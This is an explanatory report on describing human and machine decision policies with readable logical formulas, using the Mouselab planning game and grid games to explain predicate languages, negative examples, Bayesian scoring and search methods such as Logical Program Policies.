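# Describing decision behaviour with programs: searching a restricted language for readable rules

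## What a programmatic description of behaviour is

A programmatic description of behaviour is a short formula or program that specifies when a person or machine makes a given choice. To find one, researchers record many choices, fix a limited vocabulary of yes-or-no tests, and search for a combination of those tests that matches the record. People can read the result, and a computer can run it to predict choices in situations outside the record. Psychologists use such descriptions to study how people plan, and AI researchers use them to understand behaviour that a neural network has learned.

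A small planning game called Mouselab-MDP is a good running example. MDP stands for Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of making one choice after another. Jain, Callaway and colleagues (2022) describe the game's rules in *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies*. A player travels from a starting point to one of six end nodes in three steps. The start leads to three nodes, each of these leads to its own middle node, and each middle node forks into two end nodes. Each of the twelve nodes hides a gain or a loss, which the player collects only by visiting that node. Before moving, the player may click on any node to see what it holds, for $1 a click, and may stop clicking at any time. The software records every click, what it revealed and the player's final route.

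In the version used here the stakes grow with distance. Nodes one step away hold −4, −2, 2 or 4. Middle nodes hold −8, −4, 4 or 8, and end nodes hold −48, −24, 24 or 48, with each value equally likely. A sensible player therefore looks at the end nodes first, and has little reason to go on paying once a 48 turns up. In words, the rule is: inspect an uninspected end node until a 48 appears. Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder (2021), in *Automatic Discovery and Description of Human Planning Strategies*, write the same rule as a formula:

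`not(is_observed) and is_leaf and not(is_max_observed)`

The test `is_observed` is true of a node the player has already clicked, `is_leaf` is true of an end node, and `is_max_observed` becomes true once a 48 is in view. The whole formula is true only of a click on a hidden end node while no 48 has appeared.

### The vocabulary

Each click in a round is a *decision*, a pair made up of a state and the action the player took in it. The state is what the player knows at that moment, meaning which nodes are open and what they hold. The action is a click on one node or the choice to stop looking and move. *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies* (Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder, 2021) puts the number of states at over 16 million, which is 4¹², the number of ways to fill twelve nodes with four values. Counting "still hidden" as a fifth possibility gives 5¹², about 244 million. Either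 way, a table of what the player does in every state would be too long for anyone to read.

A *policy* is anything that turns states into actions, or into probabilities of actions, regardless of how it works inside. A person's habits, a trained network and a flowchart on a card are all policies. The *demonstrations* are the recorded decisions that a description has to account for.

A *predicate* is a function f(s, a) that equals 1 if a test is true of state s and action a together, and 0 if it is false. Some predicates depend only on the state (`is_max_observed`), some only on the node in question (`is_leaf`), and some on both (`is_observed`). The *domain-specific language*, or DSL, consists of the predicates a description may use and the permitted ways of combining them. A DSL can be large. For their work on this game, Skirzyński and colleagues used a grammar to generate 14,206 predicates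 from 41 basic ones.

The usual way to combine predicates is *disjunctive normal form* (DNF), in which AND joins predicates or their negations into groups and OR joins the groups.

h(s, a) = (f₁,₁ ∧ … ∧ f₁,ₙ) ∨ … ∨ (fₘ,₁ ∧ … ∧ fₘ,ₖ)

Each group describes one kind of case. The running rule has a single group. A player who opens the three nodes nearest the start and then clicks around without any clear pattern needs two:

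`(is_root and not(is_observed) and not(all_roots_observed)) or (all_roots_observed and not(is_observed))`

Here `is_root` is true of a node one step from the start. Until all three roots are open, the formula permits only clicks on hidden roots. Afterwards it permits a click on any hidden node. That gives almost no information about the later clicks, but no formula in this vocabulary can be more specific if those clicks have nothing else in common.

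In this report, a "programmatic description" is any formula or program that a computer can run and that states which actions a policy takes in which cases. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, uses "program" more narrowly, for policies with control flow such as loops and conditionals, and would class a DNF formula with rules or decision trees. The boundary is blurry, since a single predicate can contain a loop.

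### From a formula to a policy

A formula like the running rule sorts actions into permitted and not permitted. This is not yet a policy, because the formula may permit several actions at once. In *Few-Shot Bayesian Imitation Learning with Logical Program Policies*, Silver, Allen and colleagues (2020) turn the formula into a policy by choosing with equal probability among the actions it permits.

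π(a | s) = h(s, a) / Σₐ′ h(s, a′)

The numerator is 1 or 0, and the denominator counts the permitted actions. At the start of a round, the running rule is true of six clicks, one for each end node, so each has probability 1/6 and a click anywhere else has probability 0. If the player opens an end node and finds −24, five permitted clicks remain, each with probability 1/5. If the next click shows a 48, `is_max_observed` becomes true, so the rule is false of every click and the equation gives 0/0.

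So the method needs a second convention, and the published ones differ. Silver and colleagues fall back on an even choice among all actions, which would be silly here because the player would start paying for random clicks just after finding the best prize. In the flowcharts of Skirzyński and colleagues, the player stops clicking and moves once every node gets the answer "Don't click it". The same formula can therefore describe quite different behaviour, depending on a convention it doesn't include.

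The even choice is also an assumption about the player. Silver and colleagues justify it by noting that a demonstrator may pick at random among several equally good actions. But someone who always works through the end nodes from left to right follows the running rule without choosing evenly. The assumption makes it possible to compare formulas that are all true of the record. Suppose a player clicks three end nodes and neither of the first two reveals a 48. Under the running rule, the probability of these clicks is 1/6 × 1/5 × 1/4, or 1 in 120. Under the looser formula `not(is_observed)`, it is 1/12 × 1/11 × 1/10, or 1 in 1,320. Both formulas permit all three clicks, but the running rule makes them eleven times as probable because it permits fewer alternatives.

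### Describing, replacing, explaining

People want different things from a formula like this, and success at one of them is weak evidence of success at another.

A formula meant to describe a policy should match what the policy does, including its mistakes. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, looked for programs that reproduce people's wrong answers to abstract grid puzzles. They kept a program only if it produced exactly the wrong grid that the person had drawn, and found at least one for 49.1% of 7,402 incorrect attempts. These programs are useless for solving the puzzles, but that doesn't make them worse descriptions of what people did.

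When a readable policy is meant to replace another, it should be judged by its *return*, the total reward it earns. The Mouselab game shows how much return can differ from matching as a measure. Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022) computed the optimal strategy for the game in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*. Like the running rule, the optimal player opens end nodes and stops at a 48. But if all six are open without a 48 and two or more tie for best, the optimal player works backward, paying to inspect the nodes that lead to the tied ones until one route is better than the others. With all values equally likely, such a tie occurs in about 13% of rounds. The running rule stops at the tie, so it describes the optimal policy incorrectly in those rounds.

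As a replacement it is nearly perfect. A player who follows it makes 3.3 clicks a round on average and finds a 48 in 82% of rounds, which works out at a return of about 39.7 points. Skirzyński and colleagues give 39.97 for the optimal policy. (They report 39.17 for their own flowchart version of the rule. The missing half point probably comes from its wording: one question they quote asks whether a node is on the highest level among *unobserved* nodes, which would send the player on to the inner nodes once the end nodes run out.)

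Research on making learned policies readable has a related split. Saulières counts 34 works that fit a readable surrogate to an opaque policy and 54 that learn a readable policy from the start. The survey classes the Mouselab flowcharts as surrogates. This matches how Skirzyński and colleagues made them, but they then gave the flowcharts to people to follow, so the flowcharts also served as replacements.

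Claiming that a program explains the internal process is much stronger than claiming that it describes behaviour. The optimal policy for the Mouselab game is a table of values that an algorithm computed by working backwards from the end of the task. The algorithm has no step that searches for a jackpot. A person who thinks "find the 48, then go" makes almost the same clicks, and the same formula describes both.

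Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, made this point about formulas that predict clinicians' ratings of patients. If X + Y predicts the ratings, √(X² + Y² + 2XY) predicts them equally well, because the two are equal when the sum is positive. The ratings therefore can't show which formula the clinician "uses". Hoffman took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy, where calcite and aragonite share the chemical formula CaCO₃ but differ in crystal structure. Asking the person does not settle the matter either. One psychologist in Hoffman's paper described weighing scores in pairs and attending to extremes. A formula built from that description correlated at 0.88 with the psychologist's ratings, while a plain weighted sum reached 0.91. Hoffman noted that this was a sample of one.

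The newer work has the same ambiguity. LeGris and colleagues recovered a median of two distinct programs for each wrong answer that they could model, and they state that a program does not by itself explain how the person arrived at the rule. Better records reduce the number of possible explanations. Jain and colleagues note that many planning strategies lead to the same final choice, so they made players click to expose steps that would otherwise be hidden. They still had to infer which of 79 candidate strategies a player used in a given round.

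### Why restrict the language

A description could be any program, but restricting it to a fixed vocabulary makes it easier to read, because every predicate has a plain meaning and a dictionary can turn the formula into an instruction. The restriction also makes the description checkable, since anyone can evaluate the three tests of the running rule by hand to see whether a recorded click fits. "The player hunts for big prizes" is just as readable, but it is much harder to say which clicks would refute it.

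Programmatic descriptions also protect against chance fits. A sufficiently flexible model can match a handful of demonstrations in many ways, most of which fail on the next case. Silver and colleagues tested this on six strategy games played on grids. A standard neural network won all the games it had trained on and did badly on new ones, while DNF policies learned from five or fewer demonstrations could win every held-out instance of all six. In the most informative comparison, a neural network received the outputs of 10,000 predicates from the same language and could combine them in any way. It won every held-out instance of the simplest game and none in two of the others. Removing the DNF learner's built-in preference for simple predicates did less damage, leaving it with a perfect score in four of the six games. So the logical form seems to explain much of the DNF policies' success on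 new instances, at least in games whose winning tactics the language could express.

A restricted language gives less protection against chance fits as its vocabulary grows. With 14,206 predicates, there are about 5 × 10¹⁸ ways to pick five for a single group, and some of those will fit a short record by luck. A search over a large vocabulary therefore also requires a preference for short formulas.

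A restricted language cannot express some behaviour. No combination of the three tests in the running rule can express "inspect a node on a route that ties for best", so a description that uses only those tests must leave out the optimal player's backward steps. Adding predicates does not always solve the problem. Skirzyński and colleagues ran Logical Program Policies, the search method of Silver and colleagues, on demonstrations from optimal players in four versions of the game. Even with the full 14,206 predicates, it found a formula in only 26 of 120 runs. The method looks for one formula that fits the whole record, so a few rare decisions that the predicates cannot capture may be enough to make the search fail. Skirzyński and colleagues' own algorithm, AI-Interpret, avoids this by setting part of the record aside.

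### Where the approach came from

Programmatic descriptions of behaviour draw on two older lines of research. In logical and relational policy learning, which goes back at least to work by Džeroski, De Raedt and Blockeel in 1998, researchers wrote policies as logical rules about objects and their relations. Such rules are easy to learn, but someone has to design every predicate by hand. In program synthesis, a computer searches a small language for a program that meets a specification or reproduces examples, and by the early 2010s researchers were applying the idea to policies. This search can involve too many candidates. For the matchstick game Nim, the easiest of the six games they studied, Silver and colleagues counted more than 13 billion possible policies of the necessary size, and six hours of plain search did not find a winning one. They combined the two approaches in a method, first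 circulated in 2019, that generates the predicates as small programs and uses a standard decision-tree learner to join them by logic, and it learned Nim in about a second. Skirzyński and colleagues applied the method to planning in 2021, first to describe optimal strategies and then to describe people's. In 2026 work by LeGris and colleagues, a language model proposes candidate programs by editing a correct solution, and the computer runs each one to check whether it reproduces the behaviour.

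## Recording decisions and writing the predicate language

Before the search for a rule can begin, someone has to record the decisions in a form a computer can use, and someone has to write the tests that a rule may contain. Both steps limit what the search can find.

### What to record

The record of each decision should include the state as the decision-maker saw it, the action they took and the other actions available to them. The Mouselab software stores all twelve values from the start, so the recorded state must leave out those the player has not uncovered. If predicates could use the hidden values, a search might return the rule "click a node that hides a 48", which fits every click that happened to uncover a 48 but which no player could follow.

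A snapshot of the open nodes can omit something the choice depended on. Several Mouselab predicates concern the previous click, such as whether it revealed a 48, but a list of open nodes doesn't show which one the player opened last. The record therefore has to keep the clicks in order. Silver and colleagues had a similar problem when they applied their method to Breakout, an Atari game in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play. One frame shows the ball's position but not its direction, so they built each state from two consecutive frames.

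Stopping is also a decision. In the Mouselab data, each node has a number, and 0 means the player ended the search. A player who follows the running rule never clicks after seeing a 48, so a file of clicks alone would contain no decisions made with a 48 in view, and a reader couldn't tell from it that the 48 mattered.

Outside games like Mouselab, people's planning often leaves no trace to record. For chess, Skirzyński and colleagues propose giving the player a second board to try out moves and countermoves before playing on the real one. The recorded actions would then be the moves the player considered. Acting out thoughts may well change them, a risk with any method of this kind.

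The file must also record who made each decision and in which part of the experiment. The main Mouselab data set has 180 participants, each with 20 training rounds and 10 test rounds, or 5,400 rounds in all. One group received feedback on every click, and this feedback was designed to teach the optimal strategy. Without these labels, a researcher could not distinguish what people do unprompted from what the experiment taught them.

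### Where negative examples come from

A record contains only the actions people took. To learn where a rule is false, the computer also needs actions that they rejected, and nobody writes those down. Silver and colleagues generate them by treating every action the demonstrator could have taken, but didn't, as a negative example. If D is the set of demonstrations, the set of negatives is

D̄ = {(s, a′) : (s, a) ∈ D, a′ ≠ a}

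Some of these labels are wrong, because the demonstrator may have passed over an action that was just as good. Silver and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the wrong labels to be a small fraction of the total, which is true in some of their games. In Checkmate Tactic, a chess puzzle with two kings and a queen on a board of up to 20 by 20 cells, the winning tactic accepts one cell at each step (first the queen, then the cell between the kings). On the largest board, each step therefore gives 399 negatives, all of them correct.

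The labels are less reliable in Chase, where the player has to wait until a fleeing rabbit runs into a corner and can pass the time by clicking any grey wall. When a demonstrator clicks one wall, every other grey wall is wrongly labelled as a negative example. The formula learned for Chase used 97 predicates, compared with 9 to 34 in the other five games. The wrong labels may have contributed to this, but Silver and colleagues don't investigate the cause.

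The assumption fails badly in Mouselab. At the start of a round, the player can open any of the twelve nodes or stop, which makes 13 options. If the player opens an end node, the other 12 options become negatives. Five of these (42%) are wrongly labelled, because they are end nodes that were exactly as good as the one opened.

In their work on optimal players, Skirzyński and colleagues avoid the problem by using the policy to choose the negatives. They had computed the value of each action in each state, so they could label only the worse actions as negatives. At the first click, the six inner nodes and stopping become negatives, and the five equally good end nodes get no label. This works for any policy that a researcher can query, such as a table of values or a trained network, but a person cannot supply such ratings. For their study of people, they fitted statistical models to groups of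 similar click sequences and used the models' ratings instead, so any error in a model carries over into the labels.

*What to Represent, How to Act* (2026), a paper on learning policies from a few demonstrations, goes back to using untaken actions as negatives, either all of them or a sample. It assumes that the expert always takes the same action in the same state. Under that assumption, an untaken action is correctly labelled negative even if it would have worked equally well, because the aim is to reproduce what this expert does. But the predicates must then be able to express the expert's habits. A player who always opens end nodes from left to right meets the assumption, but the Mouselab language can't express this habit because it has no test for left or right.

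### A small grammar for grid games

A grammar that generates predicates is a set of replacement rules. Generation starts from a symbol that stands for "any predicate" and replaces symbols until only concrete terms remain.

The grid language of Silver and colleagues has five building blocks, which they modelled on how a person might move their attention around a picture.

| Building block | What it does |
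|---|---|
| `at_action_cell` | Attends to the cell the player may click, then checks a condition |
| `at_cell_with_value` | Attends to a cell that holds a given value, then checks a condition |
| `cell_is_value` | Checks whether the attended cell holds a given value |
| `shifted` | Moves attention by a fixed offset, then checks a condition |
| `scanning` | Moves attention step by step in one direction and checks which of two conditions comes true first |

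These are enough to state the winning tactic for Nim, in which two players take turns removing matchsticks from two columns. The tactic is to make the columns level. If the left column is the taller, the correct click is on a matchstick whose right-hand neighbour is empty and whose lower right-hand neighbour is a matchstick. Each of those three conditions is one predicate. The second, for example, is

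`at_action_cell(shifted((1, 0), cell_is_value(empty)))`

where (1, 0) means one cell to the right.

The `scanning` block lets a predicate check cells at any distance, which a fixed list of neighbouring cells cannot do. In Stop the Fall, the player stacks blocks under a parachutist to keep the parachutist from landing next to fire. One learned rule includes a scan upwards from the clicked cell that is true if it meets the parachutist before a block, so the same predicate works at any height. Silver and colleagues also give an example from chess, where one such program can check that a queen's diagonal is clear on a board of any size.

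The grammar also gives each replacement a probability, which makes some predicates more likely than others before anyone looks at the data. In a game with four cell values, the probability of the Nim predicate above is the product of the choices that build it:

½ (start at the clicked cell) × ½ (shift) × ¼ (horizontally) × ½ (to the right) × 0.99 (by one cell) × ½ (test a value) × ¼ (this value) ≈ 0.0039

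The same test two cells away has a probability of about 0.000039, because the grammar makes each extra cell of distance a hundred times less likely. The language can express "the cell seven to the right is empty", but a search that starts with the most probable predicates would be very unlikely to reach it, so in practice the probabilities limit the language almost as much as the list of building blocks does.

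### The Mouselab language

The language Skirzyński and colleagues wrote for Mouselab is much more specific to its task. Its terms, such as parents, siblings, branches and end nodes, come from the tree the player sees. It has 41 basic predicates: 14 *base* predicates about a node (e.g. `is_leaf`), 15 *general* predicates about the situation (e.g. `are_roots_observed`, which is true once the three nodes next to the start are open) and 12 *comparative* predicates that rank a node within a set (e.g. `has_largest_depth`).

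Two operators combine these, and most of the 14,206 predicates come from them. The operator `among` takes a condition and a comparison. It is true of a node that meets the condition and ranks first in the comparison with the other nodes that meet it. It can also take a condition alone. The operator `all` is true if every node that meets the condition passes the comparison. Logicians call such predicates second-order because they take other predicates as inputs.

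A rough count shows why the total is so large. The 14 base predicates and their negations make 28 tests, which give about 400 conditions of one or two tests each. Combining each condition with 12 comparisons, once under `among` and once under `all`, gives nearly 10,000 predicates. The real grammar forbids some of these combinations and adds tests that contain numbers, such as "at least n nodes are open".

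Suppose a player has opened the three nodes next to the start and found 4, −2 and 2. One compound predicate that appears in the descriptions of people's strategies takes four steps to build:

1. `is_root` is true of the three nodes next to the start.
2. `not(is_root)` is true of the nine nodes further out.
3. `not(is_observed) and not(is_root)` keeps those of the nine that are still hidden, which for now is all of them.
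4. `among(not(is_observed) and not(is_root) : has_parent_highest_value)` keeps the hidden outer nodes whose parent shows the highest value.

The finished predicate is true of one click, on the middle node behind the 4. If that node holds 8, the predicate becomes true of the two end nodes behind it, since 8 is now the highest value shown by any hidden node's parent. If it holds −8, the predicate becomes true of the middle node behind the 2 instead. So one predicate describes a player who follows a promising branch outwards and leaves it after a bad result. A test of one node in isolation could not describe this player, because whether a value is the highest depends on the other nodes.

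The `all` predicates have a different use. For example, `all(not(is_observed), has_largest_depth)` is true when every hidden node lies on the same level, as happens once a player has opened everything except the end nodes. Its value is the same for every click in a given state, so it can mark when behaviour changes but cannot pick out a node.

### Turning a decision into zeros and ones

The computer evaluates every predicate on every possible action and writes 1 for true and 0 for false. Each action becomes a row, and each predicate a column. Suppose a player has opened one end node, found −24, and now opens its sibling, the other end node behind the same middle node. With five predicates, part of the result looks like this:

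| Possible click | `is_observed` | `is_leaf` | `is_root` | `is_max_observed` | `is_previous_observed_sibling` | Label if all untaken actions are negative | Label if only worse actions are negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sibling end node (the player's choice) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | positive | positive |
| End node on another branch | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | negative | none |
| Middle node | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | negative | negative |
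| Node next to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | negative | negative |
| End node already open | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | negative | negative |

The player's decision is now the row (0, 1, 0, 0, 1). The remaining task, a standard one in machine learning, is to find a logical combination of columns that is true for the positive rows and false for the negative ones.

The choice of negatives affects which rule is learned. If all untaken actions are negative, only the last predicate separates the player's choice from an end node on another branch, so a learning algorithm may include it, which would imply that the player prefers siblings. That preference may be real, or the player may have been picking end nodes at random and happened to click a sibling. Skirzyński and colleagues found that opening end nodes sibling by sibling is a common human strategy. Negatives based on the optimal policy's ratings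 would hide this strategy, because the order makes no difference to an optimal player. Those ratings suit a researcher studying what makes a click good, but a researcher studying a person's habits needs negatives that include the equally good alternatives the person passed over.

The first click of a round is harder to handle because nothing is open and the tree is symmetrical, so all six end nodes have identical rows. If every untaken action is treated as a negative example, the data contain one positive row and five identical negative ones, and no formula can separate them. A learner that minimises errors would reject all six, including the click the player made.

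The tables get large. One click on a 20-by-20 grid gives 400 rows, so 10,000 predicates produce four million entries for a single decision. For Mouselab, Skirzyński and colleagues needed up to an hour to evaluate the predicates for each group of similar click sequences, even after optimising their code.

*What to Represent, How to Act* describes a filter that deletes any predicate whose value never changes in the data and any that duplicates another. If the file left out the decisions to stop, such a filter would delete `is_max_observed`, and the running rule would lose its stopping condition. Deleting duplicates is also risky, because two predicates can agree on every recorded case and differ elsewhere. In Mouselab, "is an end node" and "is three steps from the start" always coincide, and different runs of the search used one or the other, but only one of them could be right in a tree with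 branches of unequal length.

### What the language decides in advance

Skirzyński and colleagues recommend drawing predicates from both the structure of the task and the strategies people are thought to use. For a study of how people choose between gambles, they would take the known strategies from the literature, break them into elementary operations and write a predicate for each operation. They would then add predicates about the task, such as "the least explored gamble", even if no known strategy uses them.

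Predicates based on suspected strategies are few and relevant, but they bias the search towards confirming what the researcher suspected. Drawing predicates from the task's structure makes it easier to find unexpected rules, but there are more of these predicates, so a rule is more likely to fit the data by chance.

The grid language is general enough to serve six games, but in Breakout that generality made the search much larger. Breakout has no clicks, so Silver and colleagues had to replace `at_action_cell` with four tests of which button the player pressed. The search then needed 120,000 predicates, compared with fewer than 100 for Nim. They expected to need about five million without what they call a "problem-specific hack", which limited the predicates to the colours of the paddle and the ball. The policy they learned from one demonstration matched the expert's score over 500 frames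 from all ten new starting positions. But this search could not have revealed whether the expert paid attention to the bricks, because none of the predicates could test for them.

Predicates can also be too specific or too general. The search fits formulas to one part of the demonstrations and checks them on the rest. If a formula rules out any one of the remaining decisions, it gives the whole set a probability of zero. A very specific predicate, such as "node 7 shows −24", may fit the first part perfectly and fail on the rest. Very general predicates do not distinguish the player's clicks from the alternatives, so a formula that excludes the alternatives also excludes some of the clicks. Skirzyński and colleagues warn that either fault can leave the search with no usable formula, and avoiding both may take a lot of tuning.

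A missing predicate is a more lasting problem, because further searching can't make up for it. The Mouselab language can test for the highest and lowest values but not the second-highest, so the search could not find a fairly common human strategy that stops after two second-highest values in a row.

Skirzyński and colleagues spent about two weeks of a 20-day study analysing the planning task and creating its language. Computation took about five days and reading the results about one. They compare the 20 days with roughly 120 for an earlier manual analysis of the same data, though that analysis produced 79 strategies and the automatic method produced five. They expect a new planning task to take no longer, because they could reuse much of the Mouselab language.

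By 2026 researchers were using language models for some of this work. In *What to Represent, How to Act*, a language model reads the demonstrations and writes the predicates as short Python functions, and a learner similar to that of Silver and colleagues combines them. The paper compares these predicates with the original hand-written language on five of the six grid games. It calls the hand-written language an "oracle" because it already contains the distinctions the games require. The generated predicates did as well or better in some games and worse in one of the harder ones.

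## Searching the language for a rule

The simplest way to find a formula that fits the table of zeros and ones would be to check every formula the language allows, starting with the shortest, but this takes far too long unless the vocabulary is tiny.

### Why trying every formula fails

In Nim, the winning tactic takes six predicates in two groups of three, one group for each column that might be taller. The tactic uses predicates of two sizes, and the grid language has 108 of the smaller size. There are about 1.9 billion ways to choose six of those 108. Any of the six may have a NOT in front, which multiplies the total by 64, and there are 203 ways to divide six predicates into groups joined by OR. That makes about 25 trillion formulas. Silver and colleagues give a low estimate of 13 billion, which equals the number of ordered lists of up to five different predicates and so leaves out the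 negations and the groups.

Their plain search went through whole formulas in order of probability. It soon found a simple one that won about 45% of the held-out Nim instances, but it never found a winning policy for Nim, and it won no instances of the other five games.

*Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) uses Popper, a program that searches for logical rules consistent with a set of examples, to learn building tasks from demonstrations. Searching for a single program for the whole task would be very difficult or impossible, so the user supplies an ordered list of smaller targets, such as which materials may go on which level and what counts as a tower. Popper learns a rule for each target in turn and can use the rules it has already learned to build later ones. This keeps each search small, but the user has to know beforehand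 how the task breaks down, which is difficult if the aim is to discover an unknown strategy.

### Searching over predicates instead

Logical Program Policies, the method of Silver and colleagues, searches over predicates and leaves the work of joining them to a decision-tree learner, which is very fast. A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no tests, and here each path through it ends in "accept" or "reject". The method repeats five steps:

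1. Take the next predicate from a list that runs from the most to the least probable under the grammar.
2. Compute its value for every recorded action and every negative example, and add the result as a new column.
3. Fit a decision tree to all the columns so far. Do this five times with different random seeds, because the learner makes some of its choices at random.
4. Turn each tree into a formula and score it.
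5. Keep the formula if it scores higher than the worst of the best 25 found so far.

With 10,000 predicates per game, this comes to 50,000 trees, which a laptop can manage.

Step 4 is mechanical. Suppose the learner produces this tree from a Mouselab record:

```
is_leaf?
  no  -> reject
  yes -> is_observed?
           yes -> reject
           no  -> is_max_observed?
                    yes -> reject
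                    no  -> accept
```

Only one path ends in "accept". Joining the answers along it with AND gives the running rule, `is_leaf and not(is_observed) and not(is_max_observed)`. If a tree has several accepting paths, each becomes an AND group and OR joins the groups, so every decision tree translates into disjunctive normal form.

The score is the product of two probabilities. The *prior* is the probability of the formula before anyone looks at the data, and the *likelihood* is the probability of the recorded actions if the player had followed the formula.

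score(h) = [p(f₁) × p(f₂) × … × p(fₙ)] × [π(a₁ | s₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × … × π(a_T | s_T)]

The first bracket is the prior, the product of the grammar's probabilities for the n predicates in the formula. Every extra predicate lowers it, and a complicated predicate lowers it more than a simple one. The prior doesn't depend on how the predicates are joined, so "A and B" has the same prior as "A or B". The second bracket is the likelihood, which treats all permitted actions as equally likely to be chosen. A formula that rules out any recorded action scores zero, although Silver and colleagues also tried a likelihood that allows for errors.

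The search can stop once the next predicate on the list has a lower probability than the score of every formula in the best 25. All the factors in the score are at most 1, so no formula can score higher than the probability of its least probable predicate, and no formula containing the next predicate could enter the best 25. In practice, a fixed limit on the number of predicates will normally end the search first. If a formula in the best 25 has six predicates, each with a probability of about 0.004 like the Nim predicate in the last section, their prior alone is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵, and the search would have to go through every predicate more probable than that.

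To choose an action, the method averages the probabilities that all 25 formulas give each action, weighting each formula by its share of their total score. It then takes the action with the highest average. Silver and colleagues found that this gave modestly better play than the single best formula. The weighted average is much less useful as a description, because nobody can read 25 weighted formulas as one rule. A researcher who wants to know what a player does would read the best formula and perhaps check how different the runners-up are.

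### Four clicks worked by hand

Suppose a Mouselab player opens four nodes, all end nodes, and finds no 48. To keep the arithmetic short, this example ignores the option of stopping. The search compares two formulas, `not(is_observed)` and `is_leaf and not(is_observed)`.

Under the longer formula, the player chooses among six nodes, then five, then four, then three:

1/6 × 1/5 × 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/360

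Under the shorter one, the choice is among all the hidden nodes:

1/12 × 1/11 × 1/10 × 1/9 = 1/11,880

The longer formula therefore makes the four clicks 33 times as probable. It also contains an extra predicate, `is_leaf`. If the grammar gives that predicate a probability of 1/20, the longer formula's prior is 20 times lower, and its posterior probability is 33/20, or 1.65, times the shorter formula's.

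With three clicks instead of four, the likelihood ratio would be only 11, and the shorter formula would lead by 20 to 11. After five end nodes in a row, the ratio is 132 and the longer formula wins by 6.6 to 1. The result also depends on the grammar. If `is_leaf` had a probability of 1/50, the longer formula would need five clicks to win instead of four. Whoever sets the grammar's probabilities therefore decides how much evidence is needed before the search infers that a player prefers end nodes.

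If the vote included only these two formulas, the longer would have a weight of 62% and the shorter 38%. With two end nodes and six inner nodes still hidden, the longer formula gives each hidden end node a probability of 1/2, and the shorter gives each of the eight hidden nodes 1/8. The weighted average is about 0.36 for each end node and 0.05 for each inner node, so the method would click an end node.

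The full running rule has a third predicate, `not(is_max_observed)`. No 48 has appeared, so this predicate is true of every click. Including it lowers the prior and leaves the likelihood at 1/360. Four clicks like these can't support a stopping condition even if the player has one in mind, and the search will leave it out until the record includes rounds in which a 48 appeared.

### Results in the six games

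For each game, Silver and colleagues had 11 training instances and 9 test instances. They wrote expert policies to supply the demonstrations, and a learned policy won a test instance if it reached the goal within 60 moves. For each number of demonstrations from one to ten, they drew ten training sets. They reported the average result, which is what to expect from demonstrations picked at random, and the best result, which is what a good teacher might achieve.

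With well-chosen training sets, two demonstrations were enough for a perfect score in Nim, three in Stop the Fall and four in Chase. Checkmate Tactic took five, as did Reach for the Star, where the player builds a staircase for a robot to climb to a star. In Fence In, where the player has to enclose a sheep, one demonstration was enough to learn a fence-building method that worked on many new maps. The search had to go through fewer than 100 predicates in Nim, fewer than 1,000 in Checkmate Tactic and Chase, and fewer than 10,000 in the other three games.

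The standard neural network that did badly on new games was one of three baselines. A simpler baseline judged each click by the eight cells around it, and outside Nim it rarely won even its training games. A fully convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors everywhere on the grid, did better than the standard network in four games but was still far behind the formulas. With more data, the fully convolutional network reached a perfect test score after 100 demonstrations in Nim and 500 in Checkmate Tactic, and the standard network did so after 1,000 and 5,000.

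Silver and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of their method to see which mattered. The table gives the share of test instances that each version won.

| Version | Nim | Checkmate Tactic | Chase | Stop the Fall | Reach for the Star | Fence In |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Neural network on the predicates | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
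| Same network, with a penalty that favours few inputs | 1.0 | 0.11 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Trees, with all formulas equally probable beforehand | 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Trees, with a prior that only counts predicates | 1.0 | 0.78 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The penalty should have made the network rely on a few predicates, as the formulas do, but the third row shows that, surprisingly, it made the results worse. A different penalty strength might have worked, but generally favouring few inputs did not make the network good at learning rules here.

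The last two rows are hard to interpret because there are only nine test instances. A score of 0.78 means two losses, which could easily be luck. The only large drop is in Checkmate Tactic without any prior. In the other games, the order of the list probably helps, because a search that starts with simple predicates favours simple formulas even if the score gives them no advantage.

The experts never made a mistake, and each followed a tactic simple enough to describe in a sentence or two, which made the search easier. In Mouselab, the same method usually found no formula.

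### Asking for the shortest formula

Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, built a system that lets a robot answer questions about its own controller, including controllers learned by deep reinforcement learning. To answer "when do you do X?", the system collects the states in which the robot does X and searches for the shortest logical formula that is true in all of those states and no others. The formula is built from predicates that each come with a plain English phrase, so it translates directly into a sentence.

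To find the formula, Hayes and Shah use the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a procedure from the 1950s for simplifying logical expressions. It is short enough to work through by hand. Suppose someone asks a Mouselab player who follows the running rule, "When do you stop?" Take three predicates about the state:

- A: a 48 is in view
- B: all the end nodes are open
- C: a −48 is in view

With 1 for true and 0 for false, there are eight possible states. The player stops in six of them (100, 101, 110, 111, 010 and 011) and carries on in the other two (000 and 001).

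The first stage merges states that differ in a single digit and puts a dash where they differ. So 100 and 101 become `10-`, and 110 and 111 become `11-`. Those two also differ in one digit, so they merge into `1--`, which means "a 48 is in view, whatever else is true". In the same way, 010, 011, 110 and 111 merge into `-1-`, "all the end nodes are open". Neither can merge further without including a state where the player carries on. Logicians call such conditions *prime implicants*.

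The second stage picks the smallest set of prime implicants that covers all six target states. Only `1--` covers 100 and only `-1-` covers 010, so the set must include both. The resulting rule is "I stop when a 48 is in view or when all the end nodes are open." It leaves out the third predicate, which never made a difference.

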